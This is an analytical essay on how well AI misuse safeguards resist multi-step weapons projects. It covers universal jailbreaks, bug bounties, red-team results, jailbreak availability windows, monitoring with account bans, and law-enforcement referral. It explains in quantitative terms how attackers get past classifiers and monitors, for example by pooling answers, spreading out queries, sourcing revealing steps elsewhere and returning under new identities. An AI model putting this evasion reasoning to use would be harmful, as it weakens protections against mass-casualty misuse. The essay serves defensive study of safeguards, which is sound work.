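A simple mixture captures the combination that worries developers most. Suppose that a share *u* of attackers hold a method that works on every question, and the remaining share, 1 − *u*, face a block rate of *b* on each independent attempt. Attackers with the method always finish, and the others finish with probability (1 − *b*)ⁿ. Overall,

completion rate = *u* + (1 − *u*)(1 − *b*)ⁿ.

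For a long workflow, the second term almost vanishes and the completion rate is close to *u*. If 1% of attackers have the method and the others face a 90% block rate on each question, the completion rate is 10.9% for one question, 2.0% for two, 1.1% for three, and almost exactly 1% for thirty. Beyond the first few questions, extra length gives the defender no further protection, because the attackers who would still finish are the ones with the method, and more questions don't stop them.

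An average block rate doesn't show this floor. If 1% of attackers have the method and the others are blocked 99% of the time, the safeguards block about 98% of all attempts. With a 98% block rate, the simple formula for 30 answers gives a completion rate of about 10⁻⁵¹, but the true rate is 1%. Raising the block rate for the other attackers from 99% to 99.9% would leave the true rate unchanged, while halving *u* would halve it.

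Retries can matter again if ordinary attackers can make enough attempts. The second term then becomes (1 − *u*)(1 − *b*ᵏ)ⁿ. At a block rate of 99%, the completion rate is about 1% with 100 attempts per question, but close to 100% with 1,000. A developer can ignore the retry term only if something else limits the number of attempts.

The formula holds only if the method works on every necessary question. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) sets a similarly strict standard for a universal jailbreak, which must turn any question into one that gets the same response a model without safeguards would give. Many jailbreaks don't meet that standard. A method with an independent 95% chance of success on each question would get through a whole 30-question workflow only 21% of the time, although its user can retry or try other methods on the questions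 where it fails.

### Many attackers

If *M* attackers work separately and each has a completion rate of *C*, the chance that at least one finishes is 1 − (1 − *C*)ᴹ. With a completion rate of 1% and 100 attackers, this is about 63%. A safeguard that stops 99% of projects may therefore be inadequate if there are many attackers and one success could kill many people.

The odds change if attackers all depend on a shared discovery. Suppose 100 attackers can finish only with a universal jailbreak, and there is a 1% chance that someone publishes one. The chance of at least one completed workflow is then 1%, instead of the 63% for 100 independent attackers with a 1% chance each, but all 100 finish if the jailbreak is published. The expected number of completions is one in both cases. The developer should expect occasional successes from independent attackers, but a shared jailbreak may produce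 many at once after a long period with none. A record of no completed workflows is therefore weaker reassurance when attackers depend on a shared jailbreak.

Clymer and colleagues assume in their main model that misuse attempts are independent. They acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative. They also simulate a universal jailbreak becoming available to everyone while an AI model is in use, which is equivalent to *u* jumping from a small value to nearly 1.

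Attackers who share answers are far more likely to complete a workflow than the same people working alone. Suppose a workflow requires answers to 30 questions, the block rate is 95%, and ten people each try every question ten times. If they work separately, the chance that any of them completes the workflow is about one in 80 billion. If they pool their answers, they have 100 attempts at each question and an 84% chance of completing it. Sun and colleagues therefore measure success across everyone who can combine answers, rather than per account. A developer who sees ten accounts making ten attempts each may be seeing ten separate attackers or one group that shares answers.

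### Answers available elsewhere

The number *n* should include only the answers the attacker must get from the model. Someone who needs 30 answers but can look up 20 of them in textbooks needs only ten from the model. With a block rate of 10% and one attempt per question, this raises the completion rate from 4% to 35%. It makes little difference to the attacker whether the model would have blocked the other 20 questions.

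Other sources are often uncertain, so a more general calculation gives each answer a chance *s* of being available outside the model. If the two sources are independent, an attacker misses an answer only when the other sources fail and every attempt at the model fails as well, and the chance of obtaining all the answers becomes

(1 − (1 − *s*)*b*ᵏ)ⁿ.

Without a model, the same attacker would succeed with probability *s*ⁿ. If *s* is 90%, the attacker would find all 30 answers about 4% of the time. With one attempt per question, a model with a block rate of 50% would raise this to about 21%, and a model with a block rate of 95% would raise it to about 5%. The increase over 4% is the model's contribution, which is why Clymer and colleagues subtract the risk that would exist if the developer had not released the assistant.

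The questions that safeguards block most reliably may also be the ones that libraries answer least well, because developers and publishers worry about the same information. If so, the formula overstates the attacker's chances by treating safeguard blocks and library gaps as independent. An alternative route to the weapon would raise those chances by letting the attacker avoid a missing answer.

### What a tester has to record

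To estimate a completion rate, a tester needs a record of every attempt that shows who made it, which question it addressed, how many attempts at that question came before it, and whether the response contained a useful answer. Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers often cannot correct misleading comparisons afterwards without logs of this sort of detail. They had to run new experiments for their own case study because existing logs were insufficient.

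Grouping the results by question shows which questions were never answered. Clymer and colleagues propose plotting how many harmful requests each red teamer gets answered in a given amount of time. They let red teamers choose the easiest requests first, which they regard as conservative because a real attacker would have less choice. But a total can hide a step with no answers. One of their alternatives avoids this by sorting the requests into categories and scoring each person on the category with the fewest answers.

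Grouping results by attacker shows how well success on one question predicts success on another. In the example of the three safeguards, an attacker who got past the random safeguard on one question would have a 10% chance of getting past it on the next, compared with 100% for the attacker-dependent safeguard. Testers can see this difference in pairs of questions long before anyone completes all 30, but only if the same people attempt many of the same questions. They couldn't see it if they hired a separate red teamer for each question.

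*Planner-as-Router* (2026), a paper on ordinary automation, measures dependence by dividing the actual failure rate of a chain of tasks by the rate that independence would predict. It reports a ratio of 1.27 for one system in a small pilot. This ratio would be misleading for safeguards. For the attacker-dependent safeguard, independence predicts that practically 100% of attackers fail, but only 90% do. The ratio is an unremarkable 0.9, even though the completion rate is 10²⁹ times as high as predicted. A tester should therefore compare completion rates, or the conditional chances that make them up.

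The number of attempts in a test limits what a tester can learn from the results about a persistent attacker. Suppose 100 attempts at a question all fail. The true success rate may be zero, but it could also be 0.5%, in which case 100 straight failures would happen 61% of the time. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have a 99% chance of getting an answer. If the workflow depends on that question, the tester has to run more attempts, extrapolate as Feng and colleagues do, or have evidence that the developer can keep real attackers well below 1,000 attempts.

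More attempts also give the grader more chances to make a mistake. If a model fails 100 times in a row, a grader that wrongly passes 2% of failed responses has an 87% chance of recording at least one false success. Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether the extra successes they saw under repeated sampling were genuine or came partly from incoherent responses that the grader wrongly passed. When they read the responses informally, they judged that 42% of requests had been answered, compared with the grader's 50%, which suggests that most were genuine. They ask researchers to publish records of individual attempts and failure rates for different numbers of attempts.

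Few developers publish attack success rates for repeated attempts. VentureBeat compared safety documents from the first half of 2026 and found that Anthropic reported prompt-injection success at 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark, and at 1 and 200 attempts in two other settings. OpenAI gave a single score, and neither Google nor Meta showed how success grew with repeated attempts.

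## Why do developers test for universal jailbreaks rather than average refusals?

An average block rate doesn't show whether the successful jailbreaks are scattered over many people and questions or come from one method that works on every question. In 2026, Anthropic reported that the first generation of its classifier guards cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. If the remaining 4.4% came from one method that anyone could copy, an attacker who needed dozens of answers could get them all.

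Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks. When Anthropic first committed to stricter safeguards, these jailbreaks were "widely accessible and easy for almost anyone to use", according to its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). To change that, the company undertook to identify the most likely ways a model could help someone build a weapon, and to put significant obstacles in their path. It set no numerical target because it saw no feasible way to put confident figures on the risk of catastrophe.

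Anthropic's tests show why an average refusal rate would be a poor target. Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic ran its guards on two public question sets about hazardous biology and related fields, and on material from its own planning trial. The guards blocked 64.6% and 72.3% of the public sets and 100% of the trial material. Anthropic had not expected to block everything in the public sets, because their creators had deliberately left out the questions closest to a real threat. Trying to raise those two percentages would mostly block legitimate scientists.

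A high average refusal rate isn't necessary to prevent universal jailbreaks. Anthropic collected attacks that had extracted detailed answers from an early version of its safeguards and replayed them against two later versions. One blocked 98.3% of them and the other only 93.1%, but testers had spent thousands of hours on the latter without finding a universal jailbreak.

### What counts as universal

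The think tank CNAS (2026) defines a nonuniversal jailbreak as one that works for only one or a few prompts. Most jailbreaks fall between that and a method that works for every question in a domain, so Anthropic treats universality as a matter of degree. It also assesses how well a jailbreak preserves the model's abilities, meaning whether the answers remain specific, detailed and correct. It calls a jailbreak that does well on both counts "highly effective".

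These two properties determine which attacks Anthropic tries hardest to prevent. Anthropic also considers them when responding to a new jailbreak, along with whether the method is public, what a fix would cost, and how much the fix would inconvenience legitimate users. It ranks attacks this way because it assumes that a non-expert needs sustained help, and a method that gives poor answers would be little use for that.

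Anthropic explicitly linked universality to multi-step harm in a draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks, published in 2026. The scale rates how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. The second criterion measures universality, and Anthropic included it because a broader technique is more likely to cover every step when the harm depends on several.

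### Paying people to find them

Developers look for universal jailbreaks partly through bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find and report flaws. In Anthropic's programme, as the company described it in February 2026, approved participants try to get informative answers to eight harmful biology questions that the guards should block. An automated grader assesses the answers. A new universal jailbreak earns up to $45,000. Narrower ones earn less, on a curve meant to encourage people to aim for universality without discouraging those who fall short. An average of more than 100 people a month have taken part since May 2025.

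The maximum payment was $26,000 in 2025. Anthropic calculated that a skilled tester who needed 50 hours would earn $520 an hour at that maximum and $900 an hour at the newer one. Because the company competes with other potential buyers, it also watches black markets for signs that a jailbreak is worth more there.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered a larger reward for a universal jailbreak. The first person to get all ten questions answered with a single prompt would receive $25,000, while the first team to get them answered with several different prompts would receive $10,000. Either result would give an attacker all ten answers, but a single prompt is much easier to share and more likely to work on other questions.

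OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the number of questions to five and again required participants to use one prompt, starting from a new chat and without triggering moderation. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the scheme into a continuing private programme, extended it to GPT-5.6 and raised the top reward to $50,000. Both companies make participants sign non-disclosure agreements, so outsiders depend on the companies to report what participants find.

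A method that works on every question in a bounty may still fail on a real workflow. If the eight questions in Anthropic's programme were a random sample of those an attacker might ask, a method that worked on only 69% of such questions would still work on all eight about 5% of the time. A successful submission is therefore reasonable evidence that the method works on more than two-thirds of the domain, but weak evidence that it would work on 30 questions in a row. For OpenAI's test, the equivalent of the 69% figure fell from 74% with ten questions to 55% with five. Participants also know the questions in advance and can adjust a method until it works on all of them.

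Testing for universal jailbreaks can also understate the risk. A jailbreak that fails on one of the eight questions doesn't qualify for the full reward, but that failure doesn't hinder an attacker who can find the answer elsewhere.

### How much work it takes

The most detailed figures come from a public challenge that Anthropic ran on an earlier version of its guards, using eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the guards on the first question, only four answered all eight. That result would be expected if about 53% of the remaining participants succeeded at each of the seven later questions. Some of those who dropped out may have lost interest. But a tester who looked only at the first question would have counted 339 successes and learned almost nothing about how many people could complete the set.

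The four participants who finished needed an estimated 50 hours on average, and none took less than 33. A method that had worked on seven questions didn't automatically work on the eighth, which took at least three more hours of active effort. On the sixth question, participants went through at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader. Anthropic later said its bounty on the first-generation guards produced one universal jailbreak. If it was referring to the same challenge, most of the four presumably needed more than one method.

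These hours don't apply directly to the guards Anthropic deployed, which covered biology, ran on smaller models and were designed to block fewer legitimate requests. Anthropic warned that those guards might be easier to defeat. It also expected both attackers and defenders to improve with practice.

Anthropic's safeguards did improve. By January 2026, the company had tested a new generation of them for more than 1,700 hours, with red teamers making 198,000 attempts to break them. The red teamers found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. During a month of real use, the new safeguards wrongly refused only 0.05% of harmless queries, so the improvement didn't come from blocking far more.

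To an attacker, the hours of work matter more than the success rate, which was one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. One person working full time would take about ten months to put in 1,700 hours, and a team of ten would take about a month. The test is good evidence that an amateur won't find a universal jailbreak in a weekend, but it can't rule out that a well-staffed group would find one.

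Government testers have had more success. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how testers from AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found several universal jailbreaks. One of them led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards, because fixing that single method would have left the underlying weakness in place. The testers had unusual advantages, including versions of the model without safeguards, documents explaining how the safeguards worked, and the safeguards' scores for each attempt. Anthropic didn't report how many hours they spent, so their work can't be compared with the 50-hour average from the public challenge.

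Anthropic regards public bounties and specialist testing as complementary, since a bounty attracts many people with varied ideas while a specialist team can find subtler flaws. But thezvi concluded from the company's August 2026 risk report that the specialists at AISI were much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other channels, and doubted that even AISI was near the limit of what was possible. A bounty that nobody has won is therefore weak evidence that no universal jailbreak exists.

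### How often a jailbreak is available

A universal jailbreak stops helping attackers once the developer learns of it and retrains the guards to block it, and they then have to wait for another. In May 2025, Anthropic predicted that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available "for 1 day out of 5–10, or less". It counted a jailbreak as publicly known if someone could easily find the method with an internet search.

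How much a jailbreak's limited availability slows an attacker depends on how the project uses the model. Suppose a jailbreak works on one day in ten, at random. An attacker who needs help on 20 separate days, because each round of questions depends on the results of the last, will need about 200 days on average. An attacker who can ask everything in one sitting will wait about ten days. Limited availability is a much better defence against long projects than short ones. Like the focus on universal jailbreaks, it relies on the assumption that attackers need sustained help.

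The average also doesn't show how the available days are distributed. If Anthropic fixes jailbreaks slowly, those days will come in long blocks. The last row of this table assumes that a jailbreak works for 20 days in a row, that none works for the next 180, and that the attacker starts at a random point in the cycle.

| When a jailbreak is available | Average time to get 20 days of help | Average wait for one sitting |
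|---|---|---|
| One day in five, at random | 100 days | 5 days |
| One day in ten, at random | 200 days | 10 days |
| One day in ten, in blocks of 20 days | About 120 days | About 80 days |

When the days on which a jailbreak works come in long blocks, an attacker with a long project may be able to finish before it stops working, while an attacker who needs only a single sitting is likely to start in the middle of a long gap. A developer worried about long projects should therefore consider the longest time a jailbreak keeps working as well as the share of days on which one is available.

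Slow fixes also increase that share. If a new jailbreak appears 45 days after each fix, and each fix takes five days, a jailbreak is available on one day in ten. If each fix takes 15 days, the share rises to one day in four.

Anthropic had reason to expect quick fixes. In one experiment, it divided about 16,000 prompts from earlier red teaming by date and had a language model write variations on the attacks in the first half. Guards trained on these variations reduced the success rate of attacks in the second half from 11% to 0.53%. Producing a new guard took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, although Anthropic thought deploying it could take days. The new guards also blocked more legitimate questions, with the share blocked in an ordinary biology test rising from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic expected adjustments like this to take between one and ten days, and allowed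 weeks or months for attacks that exposed a deeper flaw.

In February 2026, Anthropic said it hadn't learned of any publicly known universal jailbreak since launching the new guards in May 2025, which was better than the one day in ten it had predicted. But fixing the jailbreaks found privately, through the bounty and outside red teaming, had taken longer than it had hoped. It didn't say how much longer, and it was still working on a fix for the most recent jailbreak.

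The first finding is encouraging, since a public jailbreak would be available to the most people. Anthropic is more cautious about private ones. The firms it pays to search closed forums had found none, but it couldn't tell whether none existed or the firms hadn't got into the right forums. The prediction of one day in five to ten was not meant to cover private jailbreaks, and someone who has one can use it every day until the developer finds and fixes the weakness.

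The slow fixes are more worrying because they show how long a public jailbreak might have lasted if one had appeared. Anthropic says it would consider costlier measures if public jailbreaks became much more common than it expected, so it might act faster then, but it has not had to demonstrate this.

The guards can also be absent. Anthropic had said that it would treat any period when its output guards were down as somewhat like having a universal jailbreak available, but worse, and that it expected such periods to be rare. By that rule, the contractors whose conversations ran without biological guards had the equivalent of a universal jailbreak for eleven months. The Next Web reports a second failure, in which a few contractors gained access to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, running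 without biological guards that could block a response. No bounty would have revealed either problem, because bounty participants try to defeat guards that are switched on.

### Degraded answers

A jailbreak can get past every safeguard and still give an attacker poor help. The instructions that confuse a safeguard may also confuse the model or distract it from the question.

Anthropic used GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, to measure how jailbreaks affect a model's accuracy. The model normally answered 74% correctly. With some jailbreaks, its accuracy fell to as low as 32%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

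The loss grows with each step. Suppose that each of steps A to E depends on one answer and that the attacker acts on every answer without checking it. At 74% accuracy, the chance that all five answers are correct is 0.74⁵, or about 22%. At 32%, it is about 0.3%. A jailbreak that cuts the accuracy of each answer by a little more than half would cut the chance of success by a factor of about 66.

This is only an illustration. Exam questions aren't steps in a project, and a model that has to write out an answer can't benefit from guessing among four options. Errors may also cluster on a few hard questions rather than occur independently. The 32% figure was the lowest, so other jailbreaks reduced the model's ability less. Anthropic called the variation concerning because it suggests attackers could find new methods that preserve more of that ability.

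Attackers can check some answers. If each answer has a 32% chance of being right, the chance of getting all five questions right is 0.3%. It rises to about 15% if the attacker can recognise wrong answers and try each question three times, independently. So degraded answers are a much better defence against a novice who can't spot the mistakes than against a trained scientist who can.

The scores from the public challenge show a smaller loss. Anthropic graded answers by how many useful details they contained and compared them with answers from a model without safeguards. Over the eight questions, the successful jailbreaks scored 69% as high as the model without safeguards, and on one question they scored slightly higher. But participants moved on as soon as an answer passed, and their scores were mostly just above the pass mark, so the scores don't measure how good the answers could have become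 with more work.

A small trial gives more direct evidence about whether a jailbreak helps someone plan. Anthropic recruited 24 people with backgrounds in science or technology but no experience in biology, and asked them to draft a detailed plan for one stage of a biological weapons project. Eight had only the internet, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a safeguarded model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than the other two. The group with the jailbreak did about as well as the group with only the internet, even though Anthropic gave it an extra day because of technical problems.

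If that result held generally, many successful jailbreaks would provide no uplift. But the trial tested only one jailbreak, and with eight people in each group, it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Anthropic warns against assuming that other jailbreaks would do as badly. The result is a good reason to measure the quality of the answers as well as the number of questions answered, but not to assume that an untested jailbreak is harmless.

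### The attacker who can do without a universal jailbreak

Developers who focus on universal jailbreaks assume that most attackers depend on methods other people have found. A determined group could instead work out its own narrow jailbreak for each question it needs answered. It would have no reason to publish these jailbreaks or make them work on other questions.

A critic of the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for severe risks, believed that someone could jailbreak basically any model with about ten hours of effort. That is a tiny fraction of the time a biological weapons project would take, so he thought jailbreaking was at most a minor inconvenience to anyone serious about such a project. He also thought it at least 75% likely that jailbreaks would never become more than a moderate obstacle.

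His main example was weaker than he had supposed, because the public demonstration he cited involved a chemical weapon and Anthropic's new guards covered only biological weapons at the time. One of the people behind the demonstration acknowledged the mistake, but added that the team had later found a way past the biological guards too. That had taken more like 40 hours of work, and the method was general enough to extract information in a range of settings. The team reported it and Anthropic fixed it.

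The correction raises the estimate from 10 hours to 40, close to the average of 50 in the public challenge. This doesn't resolve the objection, because 40 hours is only 4% of the roughly 1,000 hours someone would spend working full time on a project for six months. A person defending Anthropic's approach in the same discussion conceded that the emphasis on universality wasn't well justified against attackers who do their own jailbreaking.

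The more answers such a group needs, the more a universal jailbreak helps it. If each narrow jailbreak took ten hours, 30 answers would take 300 hours, or seven to eight weeks of full-time work for one person. A universal jailbreak that took 50 hours would require far less time. But a group that needed only one answer could get it in ten hours and would have no use for a universal jailbreak. thezvi similarly argues that an attacker may be stuck on only one or a few steps, and that a single exchange with the model could be enough to get past one of them.

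Anthropic has moved somewhat closer to the critics' view. In May 2025, it thought an attacker was unlikely to find a private universal jailbreak well before bounty participants and other testers did. By February 2026, it called it "plausible" that an attacker would find one, though still less likely than an attacker using a public jailbreak. It argued that extensive red teaming had found only a limited number of universal jailbreaks, that most seemed to make the model's answers considerably worse, and that many exploited overlapping weaknesses, so fixing one might also block others that nobody had reported.

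Under Anthropic's draft scale for cybersecurity, assessors can also raise a jailbreak's rating if a specific output is dangerous enough by itself, even when the technique is narrow or unreliable. A similar rule for biology would give a high rating to a jailbreak that answered only one question, if that answer removed a bottleneck.

Defenders of the current approach also point out that an attacker may not know when a narrow jailbreak has worked, because a wrong answer can look plausible. The public challenge supports this argument, since some questions took dozens of rounds even though a grader showed participants when an answer was good enough. A real attacker gets no such feedback until something fails in the laboratory. This protection is weaker against a group that includes a trained biologist, and such a group is also the most likely to need only a few answers.

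Defenders also argue that searching for a jailbreak is conspicuous. The red teamers who tested Anthropic's newer guards made an average of about 116 attempts an hour, and ten hours at that rate would leave more than 1,000 suspicious requests for the company to find. An attacker could work more slowly, but would still have many attempts blocked. This argument depends on someone noticing those attempts. In February 2026, Anthropic said it had given less priority to offline monitoring, the review of conversations after they take place, because it hadn't found the results useful enough to act on.

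## What does catching an attacker once add to refusing each question?

A refusal withholds one answer, and the attacker can ask again. If the developer catches the attacker and closes the account, the attacker loses all later answers. Greenblatt based his plan for preventing catastrophic misuse on this difference. He thought models might stay easy to jailbreak and wanted a defence that would work even if they did.

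### A weak monitor and a long project

Under Greenblatt's plan, the developer leaves most biology out of its main model's training data and answers biology questions through a separate service. Several monitoring models check every query to that service, and people review the most suspicious 0.1%. He supposes that a bioweapons project needs 100 queries, and that a competent attacker disguises them so well that the system has only a 5% chance of catching each one.

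Let *d* be the chance of catching one harmful query and *m* the number of harmful queries. If the catches are independent,

chance of catching the attacker = 1 − (1 − *d*)ᵐ.

If a monitor has an independent 5% chance of catching each harmful query, the chance that it catches an attacker at least once in 100 queries is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. The monitor misses 19 out of 20 harmful queries, but only about six attackers in 1,000 finish if a single catch stops them.

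The same 5% would give almost no protection as a block rate. Someone who could ask each of the 100 questions up to three times would get all the answers about 99% of the time. A block stops only one attempt, whereas a ban takes away the attacker's account, no matter how many queries got through before.

Greenblatt also wants the developer to report the attacker to the FBI. Investigators can follow the attacker to other accounts and other companies' models. Because the laboratory work is likely to take months, they can also stop the attacker after the model has given its last answer, when a refusal would be too late.

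Bans also make the monitors harder to defeat. Greenblatt mainly hopes that an attacker searching for a jailbreak can't experiment for long on the real system before losing access. None of this helps with models that anyone can download, since no company sees the queries.

### Retries under the threat of a ban

Suppose that an attacker can make unlimited independent attempts, but that each blocked attempt has a chance *c* of leading to a ban that ends the project. An attempt produces an answer with probability 1 − *b* and a ban with probability *bc*. Otherwise nothing has changed, and the attacker tries again. The chance that the answer comes before the ban is therefore (1 − *b*) / (1 − *b* + *bc*), and for *n* necessary answers,

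completion rate = [(1 − *b*) / (1 − *b* + *bc*)]ⁿ.

The table gives the result for a workflow of 30 answers.

| Block rate | No bans | 0.1% of blocks lead to a ban | 1% of blocks lead to a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 97% | 74% |
| 95% | 100% | 57% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 100% | 6% | About 1 in a billion |

Refusals and bans work far better together than either does alone. In the first column, raising the block rate only delays the attacker. In the last column, raising it from 50% to 95% cuts the completion rate from 74% to 0.5%, because the attacker risks many more blocks for each answer.

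OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) helps show the value of limiting an attacker's attempts. It reports tests of the model against attackers that adjust their approach over several turns, and plots the results by number of attempts. The model passes at a given number only if it avoids unsafe help in every attempt. Account enforcement determines how many attempts a real attacker gets.

A block adds nothing to detection if nobody acts on it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group in Yemen that used Claude to develop software for guided weapons. The safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all, and the blocks evidently didn't lead to a ban before the group test-fired a rocket. The group returned within hours to ask why the test had apparently failed. Anthropic eventually found and banned the accounts, and it has since launched classifiers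 aimed at weapons development.

### How far the 99.4% can fall

Greenblatt's figure is sensitive to both the number of queries and the chance of catching each one.

| Harmful queries | Chance of catching each | Chance of catching the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 99.4% |
| 50 | 5% | 92% |
| 30 | 5% | 79% |
| 10 | 5% | 40% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 39% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 5% |

A short project gives the monitor too few chances to catch the attacker. This is a problem if Anthropic's estimate of dozens of queries is closer to the truth than Greenblatt's hundreds, and a bigger one if the attacker is an expert who needs only ten. Greenblatt's proposed test is also harder for the monitor than his example. He would have a red team of biology and language-model experts attempt perhaps 50 varied bioterrorism queries, and would accept the system only if it was very likely to catch them. A monitor with a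 5% chance of catching each query would miss about one such team in thirteen.

The 0.5% chance applies to queries that look like ordinary laboratory work. A real project would probably mix these with a few much more revealing ones. If the monitor has a 0.5% chance of catching each of 90 queries and a 45.5% chance of catching each of the other ten, the average is still 5%, but the chance of catching the attacker rises to about 99.9%. This variation therefore helps the developer. The attacker can remove that advantage by finding the ten revealing answers elsewhere, which would leave a 36% chance of being caught on the other 90 queries.

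Differences between attackers have the opposite effect, as they did with the attacker-dependent safeguard. If the monitors flag every query from 5% of attackers and none from the rest, only 5% of attackers are caught, however long the project is. Greenblatt accepts that his approach fails against someone who can both jailbreak the model and consistently get past the monitors.

One of Anthropic's cases suggests that catch rates can be very low in practice. A researcher in a country where the company doesn't offer Claude spent several weeks using it to plan potentially dangerous virus experiments, and sent thousands of messages before Anthropic discovered the account. If a monitor had even a 0.5% chance of catching each message, fewer than one user in 100 would get through the first 1,000 undetected. Many of the messages were presumably innocuous, though, and the researcher was using Anthropic's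 weakest class of models, which had lighter safeguards. Anthropic also picked its cases because they were notable, so they can't be used to estimate a typical catch rate.

Greenblatt considers the risk from many people trying. If 200 people try independently and each has a 0.6% chance of finishing, the chance that at least one finishes is about 70%. He replies that the developer would not let 200 attempts happen without responding. If the FBI had more than three open investigations into people trying to build bioweapons with the developer's models, he argues, the developer would have to shut down the biology service or make the monitoring much more reliable, for example by paying for more human review.

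Under this rule, the service closes once the monitor has caught four attackers. If the attackers come one after another, the chance that anyone finishes before then is only about 2.4%. If all 200 start together, the monitor should catch about ten on their first query, more than enough to close the service. But the reply holds only if investigations open faster than projects finish and the company is willing to cut off every legitimate biologist because of four suspects, some of whom may be harmless.

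### Five flags among 50,000

Even a monitor that flags only 0.1% of legitimate queries would produce 1,000 false alarms a day on a service that receives a million such queries a day. If each alarm took ten minutes to review, the company would need about 21 full-time reviewers.

An attacker who spreads 100 queries over 50 days would trigger about five true flags at the 5% rate, while reviewers would see about 50,000 false ones. The 99.4% figure assumes that they recognise every true flag, although only one flag in 10,000 is true. If they recognise half of the true flags, the effective catch rate is 2.5% per query, and the chance of catching the attacker over the whole project is 92%. If they recognise one in ten, that chance is 39%.

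Greenblatt was thinking of a biology-only service, which would have less traffic than a general chatbot, so true flags would be a larger share of the total. But its legitimate users would also be asking about biology, so their queries would look more like the attacker's.

Reviewers can do better by looking at accounts instead of single queries. Suppose the 50 million legitimate queries come from 500,000 people who send 100 each, and reviewers open only the accounts with three or more flags. They would have about 75 legitimate accounts to read instead of 50,000 queries, and would have about an 88% chance of seeing the attacker's account. But the figure of 75 depends on false alarms being spread randomly across users. In reality, they would be concentrated among virologists and others whose daily work resembles what the monitor is designed to detect.

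Reviewers also need time. At two queries a day, the first true flag comes on about the tenth day on average, and a two-week backlog would still leave about a 97.5% chance of catching the attacker before the last query. But someone who asked everything in one afternoon would finish before a reviewer saw the first flag. Anthropic reports that a customer of an unauthorised reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application for virus research in about an hour. The classifier guards didn't block it, and the research may have been legitimate, but the case shows how much a person can now do before anyone could review it. Only a report to the police would still help against an attacker that fast.

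A reader of Greenblatt's post argued that people banned by mistake, such as a biology student whose innocent thesis looks suspicious, would switch to a less careful competitor, so companies would lose customers by being strict. Anthropic has since found a similar case. A platform serving life scientists, some of them at military institutions, sent the biology requests that Claude would refuse to a rival company's more permissive model.

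### Bans and identity checks in 2026

The enforcement process in OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) broadly resembles Greenblatt's. Automated systems flag accounts and conversations, and trained staff review the flagged material alongside the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. When they find an offence that warrants a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately. It may also close the person's other accounts and try to stop them opening new ones. Users can appeal. The document is mainly about violence, but the usage policies that OpenAI enforces this way also prohibit weapons development. The document does not report what share of harmful queries the systems flag or what share of flags reviewers recognise, so outsiders cannot put OpenAI's numbers into Greenblatt's formula.

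OpenAI also lists milder measures than termination, including warnings and limits on access, and says it considers past and repeat violations when choosing between them. It trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of requests with both harmless and harmful uses when they come from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. This lets OpenAI act on a suspicion too weak to justify a ban.

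How well a ban works depends on whether the company can recognise the same person later. Greenblatt expected that, in the case of cybercrime, developers might not know who their customers were and so might be unable to ban them effectively. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes checks that the company is introducing for a few uses, including access to certain capabilities and routine platform integrity checks. Individuals need a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. According to Business Today (2026), Anthropic may ban an account for reasons including repeated violations of its usage policy and opening the account from an unsupported location.

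OpenAI introduced a similar check in 2025 for organisations that use its models through its programming interface. Biometric Update reports that one ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days. Someone who wanted to come back as a new organisation would have to wait or find another person's ID.

Most Claude users have probably never shown an ID, and Anthropic's experience suggests that determined people return quickly after a ban. In May 2026, its biological classifier guard blocked a request for help with a grant application, and a worrying connection to a military research institute prompted the company to investigate. That one request led it to a platform for life scientists with dozens of users. Anthropic banned the associated accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that had hidden the users' location, and informed other AI companies and government authorities.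 The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using ordinary subscriptions registered under new identities.

A single catch here exposed a whole group of users, which is a larger benefit than Greenblatt's formula counts. But the formula also treats a ban as the end of the project, and this ban delayed the operator by only a few days. An attacker with a ready supply of accounts that the company can't link would hardly be worse off after a ban than after a refusal. A lone amateur, however, may find it much harder to start again than a state-backed platform, which is an unusually capable opponent.

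### Who tells the police

Greenblatt's argument is strongest when catching an attacker leads to a criminal investigation, but that step seems to be the least dependable part of current practice. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, which found that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons. Biology and terrorism experts who later read the exchanges judged some of the answers dangerously accurate. OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities. It told the Journal that most of the queries were about poisons, and that it refers such cases to law enforcement when it considers them a credible real-world danger.

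OpenAI banned these users after they had already received their answers. As far as is known, they were free to continue with another company's model. Their cases would not have counted towards Greenblatt's limit of three open investigations, because nobody had opened an investigation.

OpenAI's restraint isn't unreasonable. Many of the hundreds may have been curious or writing fiction, and a police force that received every such case would soon have the same problem as the reviewers. OpenAI says it notifies law enforcement when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. That standard suits someone threatening to attack a school next week, but it suits a weapons project less well, because the harm isn't imminent in the early months, when an investigation would do the most good.

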